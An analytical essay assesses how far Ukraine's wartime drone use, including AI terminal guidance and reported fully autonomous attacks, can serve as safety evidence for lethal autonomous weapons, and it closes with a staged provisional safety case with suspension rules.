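Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022 and cannot wait for testers to answer every question before it uses its drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots", so he had a reason to choose a high figure. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to drones. People still fly most of these drones, so the figures show how much Ukraine depends on drones, not how well autonomous ones work.

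### Why an army might not wait

In a war, people can also die because a weapon is delayed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loitering munition would save 20 soldiers a month by destroying attacking tanks. Its makers have flown 600 trials without a failure and need two more years to support their target of one failure in 1,000. If the army launched 5,000 munitions in those two years, the trial results would be compatible with 25 unintended engagements, compared with 5 at the target rate. If each of the 20 extra engagements killed two people, early fielding would save 480 soldiers over the two years and kill 40 people.

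The result depends heavily on what autonomous attack is compared with. Suppose the same munition would save 18 soldiers a month if an operator approved every attack, and would cause none of the extra deaths. Letting it attack without approval would then save another 48 lives over two years and cause 40 deaths, so a small error in any of these guesses could reverse the result. Most of the people saved would be soldiers, but those killed might include farmers.

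Combat also exposes problems that a test range may miss. According to Molloy, Ukraine's small attack drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz radio bands in 2023. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, as each side tried to escape the other's jamming. Tests against jammers modeled on those used in 2023 would have given misleading results two years later.

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that the usual sequence of requirements, tender, development, testing, production and fielding is too slow for a war like the one in Ukraine. He was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020 and has an interest in presenting its methods as a model, but other evidence supports his point about speed. The American company Skydio sent its X2 reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2022. The drone could not change frequency, so Russian jamming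 cut its links. Skydio staff made more than 30 visits over the next two years and used what they learned to build a drone that copes much better with jamming. But Skydio's team had warned about the weakness beforehand, and the X2 followed American requirements from the early 2010s, so a test range with realistic jamming could also have exposed the fault.

The other attraction of wartime use is the number of launches. According to Molloy, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, it would take less than half a day to reach 2,995 uses, the number of clean trials the munition needs. This would be a large advantage if all the drones had the same design and somebody recorded every result.

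### How Ukraine approves and changes its drones

A new weapon in Ukraine goes through "codification", the official registration that admits it to military use. The Ministry of Defence promises to finish this within ten days if the technical paperwork is complete, according to its guide for makers, *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*.

Ukraine's government eased its rules for codifying military products on 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Previously, the technical evaluation depended on the state confirming that it needed the product. The two decisions are now separate, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. Manufacturers also approve their own technical specifications. For drones, the manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for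 a purchase, with no additional state oversight, and the manufacturer is fully responsible for quality.

These changes have different effects on safety. Evaluating a drone before anyone has confirmed a need for it saves time without changing the evaluation. Accepting the maker's own specification and certificate removes an outside check on both validation and verification, because the company decides what the drone should do and whether it does it. If the specification defines "tank" too broadly, no one outside the company is required to catch the error. The ministry's announcements mention no maximum rate of unintended engagements and no trials near civilians, so codification is not evidence that a drone meets such a limit or has been through such trials. Some makers and units may still test thoroughly.

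A further change came on 25 November 2026, as the state news agency Ukrinform reported in *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин*. Jamming equipment that has passed its tests will now be codified within ten days based on the test report, and the maker is responsible for the accuracy of the data. This rule at least requires testing. The ministry says the number of Ukrainian drone makers has grown from seven to more than 500 since the full-scale invasion began, and a slow inspectorate could easily delay them all.

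Units can also buy drones and parts directly, as UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front* reports. A disappointed unit can therefore switch suppliers, which gives makers a strong reason to fix drones that miss. They have less reason to fix drones that hit the wrong lorry behind enemy lines, because the unit may never find out.

Workshops learn quickly about faults found at the front. Zagorodnyuk describes drone operators who modify their own equipment, units with repair shops and stocks of components, and makers in constant contact with their users. Successful changes spread through personal networks and messaging apps, sometimes within days. Major modifications to long-range drones take longer, four to six weeks according to Molloy.

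The same speed makes it hard to combine evidence. If brigades change their drones separately, a hundred good results in one brigade may involve different software from the next brigade's. Even if a single army used a munition 1,000 times a week and updated its software every Monday, the results could never support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 330 for any one version. Weekly feedback is therefore very good for finding common faults but provides little evidence that rare ones are absent.

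### Guidance to a target that a person chose

Most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine begins after a person has chosen the target. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy, finds a vehicle on the video and confirms it as the target. Software then locks on to the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres or more, even if jamming cuts the link. Under the American definitions, a drone that can do only this is semi-autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that such drones still needed an operator to identify targets.

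The best-known performance figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance kits.

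The improvement is probably real, because jamming is worst close to the target, where a pilot most needs the link. Its size is less certain. CSIS also says guided drones are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits its figures only if the unguided rate was near 20 per cent. If it was 10 per cent, guided drones would be seven or eight times more likely to succeed. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so they would gain less.

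The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from launches or attacks. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 before the software can lock on, and hits with 45 of the other 60. The rate is 75 per cent of attacks but 45 per cent of launches. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point on a tank.

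In the munition's safety case, these figures would support a claim that it hits what it aims at, but not that it aims at the right thing. Guidance may even weaken the human check on targets, because soldiers can learn to use it in thirty minutes to a day. A drone that once needed a practised pilot could then go to someone with little experience of telling an army lorry from a civilian one in a blurred picture.

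Ukrainian drones face jamming from both sides. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with them. Trench Art reports that AI guidance, which still works when jamming has cut off the operator, spread widely among short-range attack drones in 2025 and reached medium-range ones in 2026. Ukraine has published no target for its use, but according to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025), it wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent a year earlier.

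Jamming is the best military argument for autonomy, but both armies also avoid it by flying drones that trail an optical fibre back to the operator. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with reports of 40 to 50 since then. The spool is heavy and the fibre catches on trees, so these drones won't suit every attack. When they do, the operator keeps control until impact and the army can keep the video, which would remove two of the munition's hardest problems.

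### Drones that choose their own targets

There is far less evidence about software that selects targets. The most detailed claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, who told *New Scientist* about a test in which ten quadcopters flew with no link to an operator and attacked whatever they recognised. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

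Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. The source is one person from the drone industry, and there is no video. The account also leaves unclear where most of the ten drones went. Even if the account is accurate, an inspection after the attack could not establish whether the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

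The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media reports that ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Without such a policy, an assessor would struggle to establish what counts as a breach or who investigates it.

Officials have been careful in their claims. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said in autumn 2025 that drones able to find and destroy targets alone did not yet exist, though some devices had parts of such a system, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk still called fully autonomous weapons immature and wrote that they often performed below expectations. Both men support Ukraine's drone programme, so their caution carries some weight.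 In June the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, said that the forces keep a human in the loop but that people could eventually slow decisions down, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026).

The product closest to the munition may be ZIR, a kit with a camera and a small computer that fits many kinds of drone. Its makers told CSIS that it recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks from a kilometre away, and that they were working towards a drone that could search a set zone without a communications link. Recognising civilian cars could help such a drone avoid them, but soldiers drive civilian cars too, so identifying the type of vehicle is not enough to determine whether an attack would be lawful.

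Another Ukrainian company, DevDroid, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people. It leaves out automatic firing because Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may wear the same uniform. DevDroid could enable the function, but first wants more feedback from ground forces about when it would be safe. This is good evidence of restraint, since a manufacturer seldom gains by admitting that its weapon might shoot soldiers on the side using it.

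There appears to be no public count of friendly-fire or civilian deaths caused by autonomous functions in Ukraine. With so many drones in use, even a low rate could mean many deaths. If 200,000 launches a month stayed within the munition's limit of 1 unintended engagement per 1,000, they could still cause up to 200 such engagements.

Evidence about Russian weapons comes mostly from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, examined a captured drone that neither sent nor received signals, and told the BBC that it could find and attack targets by itself. Examining the hardware is better than observing it from a distance, but a drone can also fly without signals to coordinates that a person entered. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) goes further and concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous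 system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. That is an analyst's judgement, and even a confirmed case would show only that Russia used such a weapon, not how often it struck the wrong people.

### Western prototypes at the front

The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, is a rare case with reported results from both combat and an exercise. A Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded hits in only five of 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which cites the German newspaper of that name. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 15 of 17 drones reportedly hit and two narrowly missed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*.

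Both samples are small, but if the true hit rate were the same, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in a hundred times. The cause is less clear. Helsing may have repaired faults between the front-line tests and the later exercise, and conditions in Lithuania may have been easier.

Accounts of what went wrong in Ukraine differ. WELT blames unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls, and found that Russian air defences were mostly not responsible. Defence24 blames Russian jamming. These explanations are partly compatible, because jamming can make video unstable. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing* adds that the drone lacked some of the AI components meant to help it operate autonomously. If so, the tests may be weak evidence of how well the finished software works.

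A separate Bloomberg investigation, which Militarnyi also describes, found that only 25 per cent of HX-2s launched in one unit's front-line tests. Nobody has established that this figure and the five hits in 14 describe the same batch, but if they do, only about 9 per cent of the drones hit anything. Published hit rates should therefore always include the number of drones that failed to launch.

Everyone involved has a stake in the dispute. According to Espreso, Helsing called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and expected it to carry over to the battlefield. The Ukrainian ministry would not discuss classified information, and the German ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the report. Launch and hit records from both trials, including the software version used on each flight, would settle most of the dispute.

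Units also rejected some weapons by leaving them unused. Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 HF-1 strike drones in a 2024 deal, and by November 2025 some 40 per cent of those delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to Kyiv Post. Critics in Ukraine found them expensive and ineffective. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 after the drones lost their links and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Its maker, Anduril, says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets.

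The Altius also had trouble without an enemy present. Reuters reported that two crashed in American tests in November 2025, one after a dive of 8,000 feet (*US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, The Jerusalem Post). In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company complains that critics built a story from "a small handful of alleged setbacks". The complaint is reasonable because crashes in testing are normal and the number of successful flights is missing. These cases still support the prediction that soldiers reject weapons that plainly don't work, but not that they would reject one whose errors are rare.

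### What combat records miss

Combat records capture successes more often than failures. A drone that hits a tank may leave video from its own camera or from another drone overhead, while one that loses its link over a wood leaves a blank screen. Suppose an army launches 300 munitions, knows what happened to 240 and finds no unintended engagements among them. If the missing 60 resemble the rest, the results support a rate of unintended engagements below about 1 in 80, but if all 60 made unintended engagements, the rate is 20 per cent.

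The evidence from Ukraine also lacks a proper comparison group. A brigade with guidance kits may have better pilots, easier targets or more money than one without them. An army could solve this cheaply by assigning the kits by lottery and counting every launch. If the true hit rates are near 15 per cent without the kits and 75 per cent with them, a few dozen launches would be enough to confirm the difference. Strikes on wrong targets are much rarer, so measuring them would require a far larger experiment.

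Finally, most civilians have fled the strip along the front, so the same software would make many more mistaken attacks in a town. CSIS notes that dense urban areas often confuse even sophisticated sensors and well-trained operators. Even ten thousand good results from the strip would therefore be weak evidence that the software is safe to use in a populated area.

### A provisional safety case

An army that can't wait for full evidence could still write down what it knows, restrict the weapon accordingly and decide in advance what would make it stop using the weapon. Parts of this idea already exist in Spayne and colleagues' interim accreditation, Koopman and Wagner's proposal for self-driving cars and the Adelard templates' option of limited deployment. Nobody appears to have published a complete provisional safety case for a lethal autonomous weapon, and no army is publicly known to have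 used one. The nearest practical example is DevDroid's decision to withhold automatic firing until soldiers report back, but the company chose to do this and no regulator enforces it.

For the munition, a provisional case might have three stages:

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed to go on | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator approves every attack, while the software records what it would have done alone | 3,000 independent encounters with non-targets and no false alarm | An operator approves a wrong target |
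| 2 | 300 autonomous launches over ground that patrols have found empty of civilians, with a second drone filming | 300 known outcomes and no unintended engagement | One unintended engagement, or 15 unknown outcomes |
| 3 | Growing batches over open farmland | About 3,000 clean uses in these conditions | As in stage 2, or a new enemy decoy that works |

Stage 1 would give soldiers most of the weapon's benefit immediately. It would also solve part of the recording problem. The munition has to send a picture before the operator can approve an attack, so the picture survives the explosion. These records would still not cover places where jamming blocks the link, which are where the army most wants autonomy.

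The rules for suspension could take a good weapon from troops who need it in a war. If the true rate of unintended engagements were 1 in 100, stage 2 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one. But a munition that met the target rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 26 per cent chance of suspension. The army could shorten the interruption by returning to stage 1 during the investigation instead of withdrawing the munition altogether.

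Software updates would also send the munition back to stage 1. The stored pictures make this more practical when updates are weekly, because engineers can run each new version on all of them overnight and look for new mistakes. That check would not cover decoys newer than the pictures, so the new version would still need some fresh encounters before it attacked on its own.

Someone outside the unit and the company would need the power to suspend the weapon, and the army would need piloted drones in reserve, or no commander would accept an order to stop using it. Such orders are possible in wartime, as the firing restriction on Patriot batteries showed in 2003. The more likely failure is that a temporary permission becomes permanent because everyone is busy. Having the permission expire after perhaps ninety days would help, since anyone who wanted to keep using the munition would have to produce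 its records before launching another.
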